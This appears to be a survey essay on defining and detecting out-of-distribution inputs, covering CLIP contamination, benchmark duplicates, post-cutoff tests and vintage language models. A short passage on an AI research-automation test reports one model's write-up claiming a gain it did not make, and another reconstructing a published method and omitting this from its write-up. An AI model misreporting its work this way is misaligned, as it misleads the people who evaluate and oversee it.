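The two teams disagree about why a model trained on CIFAR-10's pictures of animals and vehicles gave house numbers such high densities. Zhang and Wischik think a perfect model could do the same. Zhang, Goldstein and Ranganath blame errors in the model, because nobody would expect to draw a house number from the CIFAR-10 population, however long they sampled. On their view, a perfect model would give house numbers a density of zero, so any threshold would catch them. Who is right depends partly on what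 population the 50,000 training pictures represent. House numbers lie outside it if it contains only clean pictures of ten kinds of animal and vehicle, but it includes every possible image if it allows even the slightest random noise in every pixel, as in Le Lan and Dinh's argument.

### When detection can be learned

Fang, Li and colleagues (2022), in *Is Out-of-Distribution Detection Learnable?*, study whether an algorithm can learn to detect odd inputs from normal examples alone. They call detection learnable if, as the examples accumulate, the algorithm's expected error approaches that of the best rule available to it, at a single rate that holds for every pair of normal and odd populations under consideration. They prove that no algorithm can meet this standard for all such pairs at once unless the set of available rules is trivial, although algorithms in ordinary learning theory can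 meet a similar standard for all distributions.

Training data alone can't determine which inputs are anomalous, partly because the populations can overlap. Suppose customers and fraudsters both send a certain message about a card fee. The best rule accepts the message if fraud is rare and flags it if fraud is common. The training data contain only customers' messages, so they don't show how common fraud is, and neither would more of them.

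Separating the populations does not always solve the problem. Fang and colleagues prove a second impossibility result for populations that don't overlap, which applies when the available rules are limited in complexity but can accept an unlimited number of different inputs. They also show that, for standard fully connected networks, detection between separate populations is learnable if and only if the number of possible inputs is finite. In that case, a growing sample eventually includes nearly every normal input, and the algorithm can reject the rest. Requests to a language model technically meet this condition, since only finitely many strings fit within any length limit, but no training set will ever cover the 10⁴⁰ possible passages of forty words.

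Fang and colleagues conclude that developers should not expect "a universally working algorithm" and will need different methods for different situations. *On the Learnability of Out-of-distribution Detection* (2024), an extended version of the work, widens the analysis to functions that rank inputs by oddness, and still finds that detection is learnable only under special conditions. *A Closer Look at the Learnability of Out-of-Distribution (OOD) Detection* finds that several of the negative results become positive if the amount of data needed may vary from case to case, with no single rate that covers them all. This helps the bank somewhat, but it still would not know beforehand how much data its own case needs.

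### Detectors for language models

Developers who want to keep a language model to one job can choose both populations themselves. Zhang, Xiao and colleagues (2024), in *Your Finetuned Large Language Model is Already a Powerful Out-of-distribution Detector*, compare a pretrained model with a copy that has had further training, or fine-tuning, on examples of the job. Their score is

LR(x) = p_pretrained(x) ÷ p_fine-tuned(x)

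The fine-tuned copy represents the normal population, and the pretrained model, trained on trillions of words, represents everything else that people write.

In one test, the normal texts were newsgroup messages and the odd ones were sentences from film reviews. Given one of each, the plain probability from the 7-billion-parameter Llama 2 identified the film review less than 1 percent of the time, compared with 50 percent for random guessing. The newsgroup messages were much longer, which made them less probable whatever their subject. The ratio was right almost every time, because length lowers both probabilities. A harder test used CLINC150, a collection of short requests to a digital assistant, where the normal and odd requests differ only in what the user wants. On that test, the ratio was right for 92 percent of pairs and the plain probability for 82 percent.

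The order reversed for spam text messages, where the plain probability was right for 96 percent of pairs and the ratio for 87 percent. Zhang, Xiao and colleagues explain that spammers misspell words on purpose to get past filters, so their messages don't resemble the ordinary language that the pretrained model represents. This made the pretrained model the wrong alternative for detecting spam. When the researchers also fine-tuned the alternative model on spam, the ratio was right almost every time.

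The ratio for the question alone can fail when questions are short. For MetaMath, a model fine-tuned on mathematics problems, it was right for only 13 percent of pairs when the odd questions were general ones with yes-or-no answers. Asked whether the United States has nuclear power plants, MetaMath calculated a percentage of the states and answered 30. Replies like this are easier to recognise as odd, and the ratio for the answer given the question was right for 75 percent of pairs. That ratio did very badly for a model fine-tuned on legal text, where the ratio for the answer alone worked much better.

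A more recent approach reads a model's internal activity. *Domain Restriction via Multi SAE Layer Transitions* uses sparse autoencoders, which are small networks that translate the activity in each layer into a short list of active features, many of them recognisable as concepts. The method has three steps:

1. For each normal text, record the ten strongest features in every layer, leaving out those that are active in almost any text.
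2. Count how often each feature in one layer occurs together with each feature in the next.
3. Score a new text by how unusual its combinations are.

The new method was tested against the ratio method on Google's Gemma 2 models. For the model with 2 billion parameters, one of four categories of news article was treated as normal and the other three as odd. The new method was right for 88 to 98 percent of pairs, depending on the category, and the ratio method for 73 to 82 percent. The ratio method did better when the odd texts came from a different source, with over 99 percent against 92 on newsgroup messages and full-length film reviews. It also did better on CLINC150, by 87 percent to 74, though the gap nearly closed with the 9-billion-parameter model. CLINC150 distinguishes 150 narrow intentions, many of which activate the same features.

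Some of the mistakes in the news test show how debatable the labels are. When business news was the normal population, the anomalous articles that the detector most confidently classified as normal included a science and technology article about higher profits at Intel. When science and technology news was the normal population, the detector also classified a business article about Microsoft's messaging software as normal. The benchmark counts both as errors, but many readers would file the Intel article under business.

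In all these tests, the experimenters treated a narrow part of the population the model learned from as normal. Newsgroup messages, film reviews and business news are all ordinary kinds of web text. Liu, Zhan and colleagues (2023), in *How Good Are LLMs at Out-of-Distribution Detection?*, drew an even finer line between banking requests. "I would like to make a transfer" was in distribution, while "What is in my bank accounts?" was out. The largest of the early LLaMA models they tested, with no fine-tuning, separated the two groups in 96 percent of pairs. This is useful to a bank that wants to send the two requests to different systems, but it isn't evidence that the model would struggle with the question about the balance.

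A detector's reference population can also come from a tool its developers borrowed. *At the Edge of Understanding* scores an input by how badly a sparse autoencoder reconstructs the model's activity and by how rare the active features are in the autoencoder's own training data. For Llama 3.1 8B, those data came from a collection of a million chatbot conversations, so a kind of text could be common in pretraining and still score as unusual.

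The experimenters added typing errors to the questions in MMLU, a multiple-choice exam. With errors in 5 percent of the words, accuracy fell from 67 to 51 percent for Llama and from 91 to 86 percent for GPT-5-thinking-nano, a small OpenAI reasoning model. More features became active in Llama as the errors increased, which suggests that the detector was detecting something that matters for performance. The experimenters call the altered questions out of distribution, but misspelled words are common on the web. Misspelled exam questions may be rare there, so whether the questions are out of distribution again depends on how finely someone divides the population.

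### Detectors built on classifiers

The older detectors descended from Hendrycks and Gimpel's start with a classifier and don't mention a comparison population. Zhang and Wischik work out one that would justify them. Suppose a detector flags an input x when the classifier's answer has high entropy H(x), meaning that its probability is spread over many labels. This is equivalent to testing the ratio p_out(x)/p_in(x) if p_out(x) is proportional to e^H(x) × p_in(x). The comparison population then contains the same inputs as the normal one, but ambiguous inputs are more common and clear ones rarer. Real anomalies may not fit that description, since a cat uploaded to a dog-breed website need not look like an ambiguous dog.

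Li, Lu and colleagues (2025) argue in *Out-of-Distribution Detection Methods Answer the Wrong Questions* that relying on label uncertainty or distance in a classifier's features is a basic flaw, because neither shows whether an input came from a different distribution. To test distance, they trained a classifier on aeroplanes, cats and trucks, then tried to detect dogs as out of distribution. The dogs had almost the same features as the cats, and the detector was right for only 54 percent of pairs.

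Detectors that rely on a classifier's uncertainty can flag normal inputs as well as miss unfamiliar ones. Many photographs in ImageNet, a standard collection with 1,000 categories, show several objects, so a classifier is often unsure which label to give. Detectors could barely distinguish these normal photographs from images of unfamiliar categories. At a cut-off that accepted 95 percent of normal images, they also accepted more than 60 percent of the unfamiliar ones, on average across 14 models. Flagging ambiguous photographs for a second look, wherever they come from, is reasonable if the aim is to catch mistakes, but it does not detect a different distribution.

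Li and colleagues consider several possible remedies:

- **Training on outside examples.** Developers can teach a classifier to be unsure about a collection of unfamiliar images. This improved detection on most of the benchmarks, but accuracy fell by more than 10 percent on altered images that the classifier should still have recognised.
- **Measuring disagreement.** If several models trained on the same data disagree about an input, the data may not have settled the answer. Li and colleagues object that disagreement shrinks as normal data accumulate, while odd inputs remain just as odd. Their experiment trained only a single layer on top of fixed features, though. Whole networks could agree about every cat and still differ about aeroplanes.
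- **Larger models and more data.** Li and colleagues concede that broad pretraining generally helps. Yet even with features from a large image model pretrained at internet scale, a simple classifier shown labelled examples of both populations misranked more than 5 percent of pairs. They call this error irreducible, although a more flexible classifier might lower it.
- **Modelling the normal data directly.** This avoids the classifier but brings back the density threshold and its unstated alternative. In one test, making a model of the normal data less accurate steadily improved its detection of outside images.

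The remedy they find most natural is to add an "anything else" category, which defines an alternative through examples. They tried this with a classifier for keyboards and porcupines, using cups and skyscrapers as examples of the new category. The classifier put bottles and cans there, but it could not reliably do the same with hamsters and mice, which are more closely related to its original categories.

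## Image models: one set of tests judged against two training sets

Researchers who study image classifiers agreed for years on which tests were out of distribution, because most of them trained their models on the same dataset, ImageNet. Its training set contains about 1.28 million pictures, almost all of them photographs. To test whether classifiers had learned more than how objects look in photographs, researchers collected pictures of the same kinds of objects in other styles. ImageNet-Sketch has about 51,000 sketches, and ImageNet-R has 30,000 drawings, paintings and other renditions. Mayilvahanan, Wiedemer and colleagues (2023), in *Does CLIP's Generalization Performance Mainly Stem from High Train-Test Similarity?*, explain that such tests count as out of distribution because they share ImageNet's categories but differ from it in style, pose, scale, background or viewpoint. Models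 trained on ImageNet did worse on these tests. One standard network classified 77 percent of ImageNet's validation photographs correctly, but only 28 percent of the sketches.

CLIP, which OpenAI released in 2021, learned from web images and their captions instead of a fixed list of categories. Training places each image close to its own caption in a shared feature space and far from other captions. To classify a picture, a user writes one caption per category, such as "a photo of a Labrador", and picks the caption closest to the picture. OpenAI kept its training images private, so outside researchers often study a version trained on LAION-400M, a public collection of about 400 million captioned web images. That version classified 63 percent of the validation photographs and 49 percent of the sketches correctly, which was worse than the ImageNet network on photographs and far better on sketches.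 The people who collected the sketches chose them to be unfamiliar to a model trained on ImageNet, but many researchers took results like these as evidence that CLIP copes well with unfamiliar data.

### Near duplicates in the two training sets

Mayilvahanan and colleagues searched both training sets for the test images. They measured the distance between two pictures' CLIP features, which is one version of the nearest-neighbour definition, and counted the pictures as near duplicates if that distance was very small.

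| Test images | Near duplicate in ImageNet | Near duplicate in LAION-400M | Closest training image is in LAION-400M |
|---|---|---|---|
| ImageNet-Sketch | 0.04% | 3.1% | 98% |
| ImageNet-R | 0.3% | 1.0% | 88% |
| Ordinary ImageNet validation photographs | 2.67% | 0.14% | 17% |

LAION-400M contains the closest match for nearly every sketch. For the validation photographs, the closest match is usually in ImageNet, which came from the same collecting effort, even though LAION-400M has about 300 times as many images. If "out of distribution" means lacking near duplicates in the training set, the validation photographs would be further out of distribution than the sketches for a model trained on LAION-400M, which reverses the traditional labels.

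### Removing the closest images

A few duplicates can't explain CLIP's 49 percent on their own, since 97 percent of the sketches have none. Similarity short of duplication might, however. CLIP classified 69 percent of the duplicated sketches correctly, but only 35 percent of the sketches with no similar image in the training data. That pattern has two explanations. The model may depend on having seen similar pictures, or the sketches that resemble many others on the web may simply be easier. To separate these, Mayilvahanan and colleagues changed the training data and trained CLIP again:

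1. They removed duplicates within LAION-400M, which left about 200 million images, and added ImageNet's training pictures.
2. For each test sketch t, they found its similarity s to the closest ImageNet picture.
3. They deleted every LAION image x that was closer to the sketch than that, so that x went if s(t, x) > max s(t, z), where z runs over ImageNet's pictures.
4. They trained a new model from scratch on what remained.

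Deleting 8.3 million images, about 4 percent of the total, left the new training set as far from each sketch as ImageNet is. Accuracy on the sketches fell from 50.2 to 44.8 percent. A model trained on ImageNet that did equally well on ordinary photographs would be expected to reach about 14 percent. The closest images therefore accounted for about 5 of the 36 percentage points between CLIP and such a model. A similar deletion for ImageNet-R lowered accuracy on that test from 72.9 to 69.5 percent.

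The researchers concluded that high similarity between training and test images was not the main reason for CLIP's success, and that the scale and diversity of its data had probably taught it more general features. They also acknowledged that the experiment had limits. If a test image was a sketch of a dog, the procedure deleted very similar sketches of dogs but could leave sketches of cats and chairs. CLIP might have learned what sketches look like from those and what dogs look like from photographs.

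### Removing the whole domain

A year later, the same five researchers and two others tested that possibility. *In Search of Forgotten Domain Generalization* (Mayilvahanan, Zimmermann and colleagues, 2024) distinguishes sample contamination, in which the training data contain copies or near copies of particular test items, from domain contamination, in which they contain other items of the same style, whatever those items depict. The 2023 procedure had dealt only with sample contamination. At least 6.4 percent of the images it left in the training data, more than 11 million, were drawings or other renditions.

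To remove the domain, the researchers labelled 19,000 random LAION images by hand as natural, rendition or ambiguous, and used most of them to train programs that sorted the rest. They set the threshold for accepting an image so that 98 percent of the accepted images in a labelled check were correct. This gave them 57 million natural images and 16 million renditions. They cleaned the test sets the same way, because these were also mixed. Of 1,000 ImageNet-R images they labelled by hand, 22 were natural and 119 were ambiguous.

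They then trained CLIP on sets of equal size. The figures for renditions are averages over seven tests.

| Training set (57 million images) | Accuracy on clean photographs | Accuracy on clean renditions |
|---|---|---|
| Natural images only | 39.7% | 17.8% |
| Natural images, with 13 million replaced by renditions | 39.0% | 40.8% |
| Random sample of LAION | 37.0% | 39.6% |

Without renditions in its training data, CLIP lost more than half its accuracy on renditions and none on photographs. The missing renditions very likely caused the loss, because adding only clear renditions restored the accuracy (middle row). The first and last rows alone would leave more doubt, because the random sample also contained ambiguous images that the natural set lacked. Those images probably help too, since the random sample did nearly as well as the mixture even though it had an estimated 5 to 8 million clear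 renditions and the mixture had 13 million.

The loss was similar for training sets of 4 million to 57 million images, so the researchers expected the same at larger scales. They concluded that training on web-scale data "merely creates the illusion" of generalising to new domains. That is a little strong, because a model that had seen only natural images still did better than random guessing, which would get less than 1 percent of the renditions right, so it had learned something about drawings. Models that started with more natural images also needed fewer renditions to reach a given accuracy.

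### Why the conclusions differ

The two papers' measurements don't conflict, although the 2024 paper presents its result as a direct challenge to the 2023 conclusion. The 2023 experiment compared individual images and showed that CLIP mostly doesn't need training images closer to the test images than ImageNet's are. The 2024 experiment was about whole domains, and it showed that CLIP needs to train on drawings to get most of its accuracy on them. Both results can hold because a model that has seen millions of drawings of other things can recognise a drawing of a dog without having seen a similar one.

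(The two low scores, 44.8 and 17.8 percent, shouldn't be compared directly. One comes from a single test and about 190 million training images, the other from seven tests and 57 million.)

Whether ImageNet-Sketch was out of distribution for the 2023 model therefore depends on whether we compare images or domains, even though the model, its training set and the test are all fixed. The individual sketches were as far from the training images as they are from ImageNet, for which researchers designed them as an out-of-distribution test, but their domain was in distribution. The image comparison is relevant to whether CLIP memorised the test. The domain result is more relevant to using CLIP on a style that is absent from the web, such as the output of a new kind of medical scanner, and it is much less encouraging.

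### Where the domain of drawings ends

Comparing domains requires defining the boundary between them. In 2023, Mayilvahanan and colleagues considered removing all sketches but decided against it, partly because they could not say which images to remove. They asked whether the domain should include sketches with features not found in ImageNet-Sketch, and what to do about tattoos or small sketches on objects in ordinary photographs. The boundary seemed even harder to define for other tests, such as ImageNet-A, whose pictures were chosen because they were difficult for one type of network trained on ImageNet and share no obvious style.

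The 2024 team labelled a picture natural if it preserved fine texture and a rendition if its texture was flat or simplified. High-quality computer graphics can therefore count as natural, and so does a grainy photograph if enough texture survives. A stylised object on a plain wall or a bedsheet is a rendition. A tattoo on a clearly visible hand or back is ambiguous, as is a sculpture surrounded by real objects.

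One annotator labelled the 19,000 images, at 750 to 1,000 an hour. When two more people relabelled 3,000 of them, the majority agreed with the original label 93 percent of the time. That is good evidence that people can apply the rule consistently, but it doesn't show that the data should be divided by texture. Wesley Salmon wanted to divide a reference class by properties that affect the outcome, and the experiment gives a better argument for the rule by showing that this division affects CLIP's accuracy. Dividing by subject or camera angle might matter as much.

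The rule also assigned 64 percent of the LAION images to neither domain at the strict setting, and 25 percent even at a looser one. The experiment gets a clear result for unambiguous images by excluding the rest, so it can't show how CLIP would handle tattoos if it had never seen one.

### Choosing tests when the training data are unknown

Both studies required searching and editing the training data. Outsiders can't do that for most current models that accept images and text, so researchers have looked for definitions of "out of distribution" that don't depend on such access.

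The user of a CLIP-based detector writes a list of labels, and an image is in distribution if it belongs to one of them, as *Respecting Modality Gap in Post-hoc Out-of-distribution Detection with Pre-trained Vision-Language Models* (2026) explains. CLIP needs no further training for this, and its original training data play no part in the definition. *Recent Advances in Out-of-Distribution Detection with CLIP-Like Models* (2025), a survey, notes that "unknown" usually means the detector has been given no images of something, even when the method already has its name in text.

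Lin, Bai and colleagues (2026) built *OODBench* to test the models themselves. They consider the boundary between in and out of distribution ill-defined for models with an open vocabulary, and instead look for objects that training is likely to have neglected. They start with photographs of everyday scenes and city streets whose objects people have already labelled. CLIP and a similar model, BLIP-2, score how well each label matches its photograph. An image-label pair becomes a candidate if its score is below a cut-off or if some other label scores higher. Candidates that both models select form the hard set, and those that only one selects form the simple set. A typical case might be a small bottle at the back of a photograph of a living room.

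The mathematical argument for this method is that, in an ideally trained model of CLIP's type, the score of a label c for an image x is

score = τ × log [p(c | x) ÷ p(c)] + b(x)

where τ is a positive constant and b(x) is the same for every label. The ratio compares how probable the label is for this picture with how probable it is in general. A low ratio means that captions of such pictures seldom mention the object. That can be true of pictures the model has seen in enormous numbers, as living rooms with bottles in them presumably are.

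Each model must answer whether the image contains the object and, in a second question, whether it does not. GPT-4o, OpenAI's 2024 model, answered 92.0 percent of the questions correctly for ordinary pairs and 65.1 percent for the hard set, where guessing would score 50 percent. Google's Gemini scored 91.1 percent for ordinary pairs and 63.5 percent for the hard set. Asking for step-by-step reasoning raised Gemini's score on the hard set to 73 percent but lowered GPT-4o's. Newer models may do better, but these results show that models could miss common objects in common kinds of photograph, which matters for self-driving cars.

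It is less clear that the pairs are out of distribution. Lin and colleagues offer three kinds of evidence:

- **Training captions.** They found 50 open models with published lists of training data that included COCO, one of the photograph collections. They applied their selection method to COCO's training photographs and checked whether any text that accompanied a photograph in training mentioned the selected object. For 49 of the models, they could be confident that it did so for at most 5 percent of the pairs. With a limit of 2 percent, the number fell to 27. But the method selects objects that captions tend to leave out, so a low figure is unsurprising, and the check ignores what the model learned about bottles from every other picture.
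- **Falls in accuracy.** The training data of GPT-4o and Gemini are private, so the researchers inferred that the pairs were out of distribution for these models because their accuracy fell about as much as that of two open models. As with definitions based on competence, the label then can't explain the fall.
- **A comparison with difficult pictures.** They used an object detector to collect COCO items that were merely hard, and only about 4 percent of their own hard COCO pairs were among them. The detector's items cost some models 6 percentage points and others more than 30, while the OODBench pairs cost every model between 12 and 28. The two sets clearly differ. Still, a small object that doesn't fit the scene could be hard for every model without being new to any of them.

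In *What Remains OOD?*, Luo, Yang and colleagues (2026) give each model its own boundary between in and out of distribution. They collected images for 560 phrases, including fictional things, culturally specific things and things that change over time. A concept is out of distribution for a model, given a particular image, if the model's similarity score for the image and the concept's phrase is no higher than a threshold. They set the threshold using 2,000 unrelated pictures, such as handwritten digits and pets, so that only about 5 percent of these pictures score above it with their best-matching phrase.

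Across 37 models, the share of images above the threshold ranged from 1.3 to 79.8 percent, and from 0.5 to 59.6 percent on a harder subset. Newer models were not reliably better. On the harder subset, the average share was 48 percent for models released in 2022, 41 percent for 2023 and 52 percent for 2025. The same image can therefore be in distribution for one model and out of distribution for another, which is sensible if the term describes competence. But the threshold is an imperfect measure of competence, because a model can fall below it even when it ranks the right phrase above the other 559. The harder subset consists of images that an early CLIP model matched poorly with their assigned phrases, so it may also include wrong pictures returned by the web search.

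ImageNet also still influences the choice of tests. Before testing the 37 models, Luo and colleagues used the same early CLIP model to discard images that were too close to ImageNet's 1,000 categories or to a set of rarer concepts from a larger version of ImageNet. None of the filters compared the images with the web data the models had trained on.

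## Language models: finding or building tests outside the training data

The experiments on CLIP relied on a training set that anyone could download, search and edit. Few language models have such a training set, so it is harder to show that a test lies outside their training data. Researchers have checked whether test questions appear in an open corpus, used questions written after the training data's cutoff date, trained models only on old text, and trained models on artificial puzzles.

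### Searching the corpus

Developers usually check for test questions in their training data by matching strings. For GPT-4, for example, OpenAI looked for shared runs of 50 characters. But this method can miss training items that reveal the answer. One problem in MBPP, a set of simple Python exercises, is to write a function that flattens a nested list, turning lists within lists into a single list. Olmo 3's midtraining data contain a function that does this. It uses different names and a different method, and comes with a note describing its input and output.

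Spiesberger and colleagues call such an item a semantic duplicate. It has the same substance as the test question but different wording, so a model that learns to solve one can solve the other. To find duplicates, they took a random 1 percent of Olmo 3's pretraining and midtraining data, and all the post-training data for its instruction-following version. The search had four steps:

1. An embedding model, which converts a text into a list of numbers, processed every training item and test question. Texts with similar content get similar numbers.
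2. For each question, the researchers took candidates from the most similar 0.1 percent of each dataset, choosing either the top 100 or a random 100.
3. Google's Gemini 3 Flash judged whether each candidate was a semantic duplicate.
4. A stronger Gemini model rechecked the accepted pairs, asking whether the training item supplied the method needed for the test question.

Similarity alone would not have been enough to identify duplicates, because even among pairs that scored above 0.8 out of a maximum of 1, only 60 to 85 percent were duplicates.

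The search found a semantic duplicate for every MBPP question and for 76 percent of the questions in CodeForces, a collection of competitive programming problems. Spiesberger and colleagues call these figures lower bounds, because they searched only a small part of the pretraining data and the first judge missed some duplicates that people had identified. But false matches could also inflate the figures, because one is enough to count a question as duplicated. If the judging process wrongly accepted just 1.4 percent of non-duplicates, and its errors were independent, about three quarters of questions with 100 candidates would get at least one false match. In a check against human labels, the first judge wrongly accepted up to 5.5 percent. The second judge should have removed many of these errors, but the CodeForces figure could still be too high. The MBPP result is more secure, because the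 closest match was a duplicate for 90 percent of its questions.

The usual filters would have removed few of these duplicates. Spiesberger and colleagues reproduced the published methods of several developers and ran them on the duplicates they had found. The best single method removed 6.5 percent of the CodeForces duplicates, and all the methods together removed 11 percent. For MBPP, all the methods together removed 0.6 percent. Filters can also miss exact copies. At least 49.5 percent of ZebraLogic, a set of logic puzzles that Olmo's developers used as a benchmark, appeared word for word in the reinforcement learning data. The developers have since fixed this.

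### How duplicates affect scores

Spiesberger and colleagues tested whether training a model on duplicates of some benchmark questions also helps it answer the others. They used the 250 murder mysteries in MuSR, a benchmark that tests reasoning about long stories. In each mystery, the model has to choose between two suspects. Each story comes from a tree of facts about motive, means and opportunity, so the researchers could make duplicates by writing new stories from the same tree or a slightly altered one. After they fine-tuned Olmo 3 on duplicates of half the mysteries, its accuracy rose from 66 percent to between 86 and 88 percent on each half. Training on the corpus items most similar to the mysteries, none of which were duplicates, left it between 65 and 69 percent.

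Those experiments used a high proportion of duplicates. To set a more realistic proportion, the researchers estimated that about 4 in 10,000 training examples duplicate any given MBPP question. They then fine-tuned Olmo 3 and two Qwen models on 10,000 ordinary examples, and fine-tuned separate copies on the same set with 500 examples replaced by four duplicates of each of 125 mysteries. After ten passes through the data, the models trained with duplicates scored 10 to 11 percentage points higher on the other 125 mysteries than those trained without them.

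Part of Olmo's gap arose because the model without duplicates got worse during training, falling from 57 to 51 percent. The number of duplicates per mystery was realistic, but their total share was not, since they made up 5 percent of all the examples. The duplication rate also came from elementary programming exercises, which are common on the web, whereas the search found nothing like MuSR's mysteries in Olmo 3's data, so a benchmark as unusual as MuSR may gain much less from ordinary training.

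The improvement mostly stayed within the benchmark, a pattern that Spiesberger and colleagues call shallow generalisation. Scores on TrueDetective, another set of mysteries, barely changed. But Olmo 3 scored only 28 percent on it, compared with 24 percent for guessing, so the test may have been too hard to reveal an improvement. However, training on semantic duplicates of MBPP did raise the score on HumanEval, a different set of Python problems, from 55 to 67 percent.

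An item-by-item search would not have found the 125 held-out mysteries in the training data, yet training on the other 125 still made the models better at them. Similarly, CLIP succeeded with sketches of dogs after training on sketches of other things. Even if a search shows that a model was not trained on a particular question, the model may have been trained on many others of the same kind.

### Questions written after the cutoff

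A question written after a model's training data ends cannot be in that data. In *Time Capsule of Testable Human Knowledge*, Noever and McKee (2026) tested Qwen2.5-14B, a model small enough to run on one consumer graphics card, on 529,939 clues from the American quiz show *Jeopardy!*, broadcast between 1984 and 2025. The model answered 67.0 percent of all the clues correctly, and 65.0 percent of the 8,950 that aired from 2025 onwards, after its training data ended. The first figure includes these later clues, but they are too few to change it noticeably.

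Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.8 scored 96 percent on 300 clues from the whole period and 95 percent on 300 of the later ones. This comparison is weaker because chance alone could produce a difference of about three points with samples of this size. Noever and McKee also based the dividing date on Qwen2.5's cutoff, and Opus 4.8 is newer and may have seen some of the later clues in training.

The Qwen result is good evidence that the model was not simply recalling old clues. Noever and McKee go further, calling it "out-of-distribution reach", but they point out that the clues test knowledge much older than the programme. A clue written in 2025 might use new wording to ask for the capital of Mongolia, in a format that the show's writers have used for four decades.

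Qwen's accuracy depended far more on the type of clue than on the clue's broadcast date. The model got 88 percent of science clues right but only 58 percent of those based on wordplay, such as anagrams and hidden words. It got 48 percent on the final clue of each game, which often calls for lateral thinking. Someone following Wesley Salmon's advice to divide a reference class by relevant properties would therefore start with wordplay rather than broadcast date. To learn about questions like input (c), on events after the training data end, researchers would need to score the clues about 2025 events separately, which Noever and McKee did not do.

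A more demanding test is to ask for something that had not been invented when the training data ended. *Can AI automate AI R&D yet?* (Owen and Bye, October 2026) describes such a test by the research group Epoch AI. The group gave Claude Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol 3,000 hours of processor time each, cut them off from the internet, and asked them to devise a new post-training technique that would beat a strong existing one. The comparison was with a method from a recent paper, in which a model teaches itself from its earlier mistakes. Neither model had seen the paper.

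By a generous count, GPT-5.6 Sol achieved 35 percent of the human method's improvement. Adjusting for how much its technique slowed training lowers the figure to 15 percent, and even that seems to have come from copying older methods. Fable 5 achieved no real improvement, although its write-up claimed one.

Before Epoch AI finished its report, newer models came out whose training data probably included the paper. One of them, GPT-6 Astra, got the highest score of any model by partly reconstructing the published method. It searched the starting code for the method's abbreviation, then left the method out of its write-up. For Astra, the same task was no longer a test of invention. Even with the paper probably in their training data, the newer models still fell short of the human result. Fable 5.1 tried to implement the method but gave up after several failed experiments.

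### Models trained only on old text

Researchers can also move the training cutoff back by decades, so that everything discovered since becomes possible test material. A language model trained only on historical text is called a vintage language model. Levine, Duvenaud and Radford (2026), in *Introducing talkie*, present one with 13 billion parameters, trained on 260 billion tokens of pre-1931 English from books, newspapers, scientific journals, patents and court decisions.

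Levine and colleagues tested whether vintage models could write Python, since no computer programs existed in 1930. Each HumanEval problem came with a few other Python functions as examples, and each model had 100 attempts. They also trained modern twins with the same design on web text. The vintage models solved far fewer problems than their twins, though they improved slowly with size.

Every correct solution from a vintage model was either a single simple line or a small change to one of the examples. In one case, the prompt included a function that encodes a message by moving each letter five places forward in the alphabet. Talkie wrote the decoder by changing a plus sign to a minus sign. Levine and colleagues think this suggests an understanding of inverse functions. The change is also a fairly small step from familiar material, because such ciphers are ancient and the prompt already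 contained examples of Python.

Talkie also scored lower than its twin on standard benchmarks. Removing questions that would make no sense to someone in 1930 roughly halved the gap. Levine and colleagues suspect that badly scanned text and a different mix of subjects account for the rest.

An unfamiliar style can also lower a model's accuracy. In *A Language Model from 1913*, Luo, Shinnick and colleagues (2026) trained a model called TypewriterLM on 54 billion tokens of English from 1700 to 1913. They tested it on HellaSwag, which asks for the most plausible continuation of an everyday scene. Removing the scenes with modern subjects barely changed its accuracy. They then had Claude rewrite many of the remaining scenes in the style of the 1800s, so that "baking cookies" might become "baking biscuits at the hearth". TypewriterLM's accuracy rose from 36 to 40 percent, while the accuracy of Qwen3-4B,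 a modern model, fell from 66 to 54 percent. If the rewriting had simply made the questions easier or harder, both accuracies should have moved in the same direction.

In *Chronologic*, Underwood, Qiu and colleagues (2026) found a similar reversal with questions based on texts published between 1831 and 1930. Some questions asked for a missing phrase or sentence. When the researchers scored each model by the probabilities it gave to the possible answers, Talkie got 40 percent of these right and its modern twin got 18 percent. The twins differ only in their training data, so the same questions can be close to one model's training distribution and far from the other's.

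### Later text in old corpora

Levine and colleagues describe vintage models as "contamination-free by construction", but their results show how hard this is to achieve. Asked who was president of the United States in 1936, Talkie named Franklin Roosevelt and listed several laws from the 1930s. The 13-billion-parameter version also gave some details of the Second World War, the United Nations and the division of Germany. Its developers had used a filter to remove documents containing anachronisms, but it missed some.

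The Decoder's *Here is what an LLM that knows nothing after 1930 thinks* explains how such material gets in. A 1925 book may have a new preface in its 1960 edition, and library catalogues sometimes give the wrong date. Post-training is another route. Talkie's developers took their first worked examples from old etiquette manuals, cookbooks and encyclopaedias, but then used Claude Sonnet 4.6 to judge the model's answers. After this stage, a smaller version of Talkie wrote in numbered lists, like a modern web article.

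Luo and colleagues took stricter precautions. They removed library stamps and web addresses from the scanned books. In the worked examples for post-training, they limited each answer to words from its historical source and common words such as "the" and "this". TypewriterLM still contained information about the founding of Czecho-Slovakia in 1918 and the American Civil Rights Act of 1964. The researchers traced both to a cataloguing problem. The recorded date of a journal or other series can be the year it began, so later volumes passed the filter.

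They also measured leakage by asking several vintage models about historical events. The conversational version of Talkie showed knowledge of 0.9 percent of the events after its cutoff, and the leakiest version of TypewriterLM 0.6 percent. But Talkie showed knowledge of only 53 percent of the events before its cutoff, and that version of TypewriterLM only 20 percent. A model that cannot recall most of what it was supposed to learn may also contain leaked material that such questions miss.

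Demis Hassabis, a founder of Google DeepMind, has proposed testing whether a model trained on text up to 1911 could discover general relativity, as Einstein did in 1915. Success would be much more impressive than a one-line Python program, but leaks would be a serious problem, because a few misdated physics journals could reveal the answer. Even with a perfectly clean corpus, the model would need to produce a new theory largely from ideas in its training data, since special relativity and the geometry that general relativity uses were in print by 1911.

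Tests made from old books have the opposite problem, because modern models may have been trained on them. Underwood and colleagues avoided famous works and checked for memorisation by asking four modern models to fill in obscure names from the books. The models got none of 240 right, which is some evidence against exact recall, but the researchers still think it is "too late to create a genuinely sequestered test set" from the past.

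### Training on artificial puzzles

Researchers who generate all the training data themselves can avoid leaks altogether. Zhao, Tan and colleagues (2025), in *Is Chain-of-Thought Reasoning of LLMs a Mirage?*, did this to study chain-of-thought reasoning, in which a model writes out intermediate steps before its answer. They trained language models from scratch on puzzles about short strings of letters, using two operations:

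- **Rotation** moves each letter 13 places forward in the alphabet, so APPLE becomes NCCYR.
- **Shift** moves the first letter to the end, so APPLE becomes PPLEA.

Each puzzle applied two operations in a row, and the model had to write the result of each. The researchers varied which pairs of operations appeared in training. The last column gives the share of puzzles in which the model got every step and the final answer right.

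| Condition | Pairs in training | Pair in the test | Fully correct |
|---|---|---|---|
| Same pair | Rotation–rotation | Rotation–rotation | 100% |
| New combination of known operations | Every pair except shift–shift | Shift–shift | 0.01% |
| One new operation | Rotation–rotation | Rotation–shift | 0% |
| Only a new operation | Rotation–rotation | Shift–shift | 0% |

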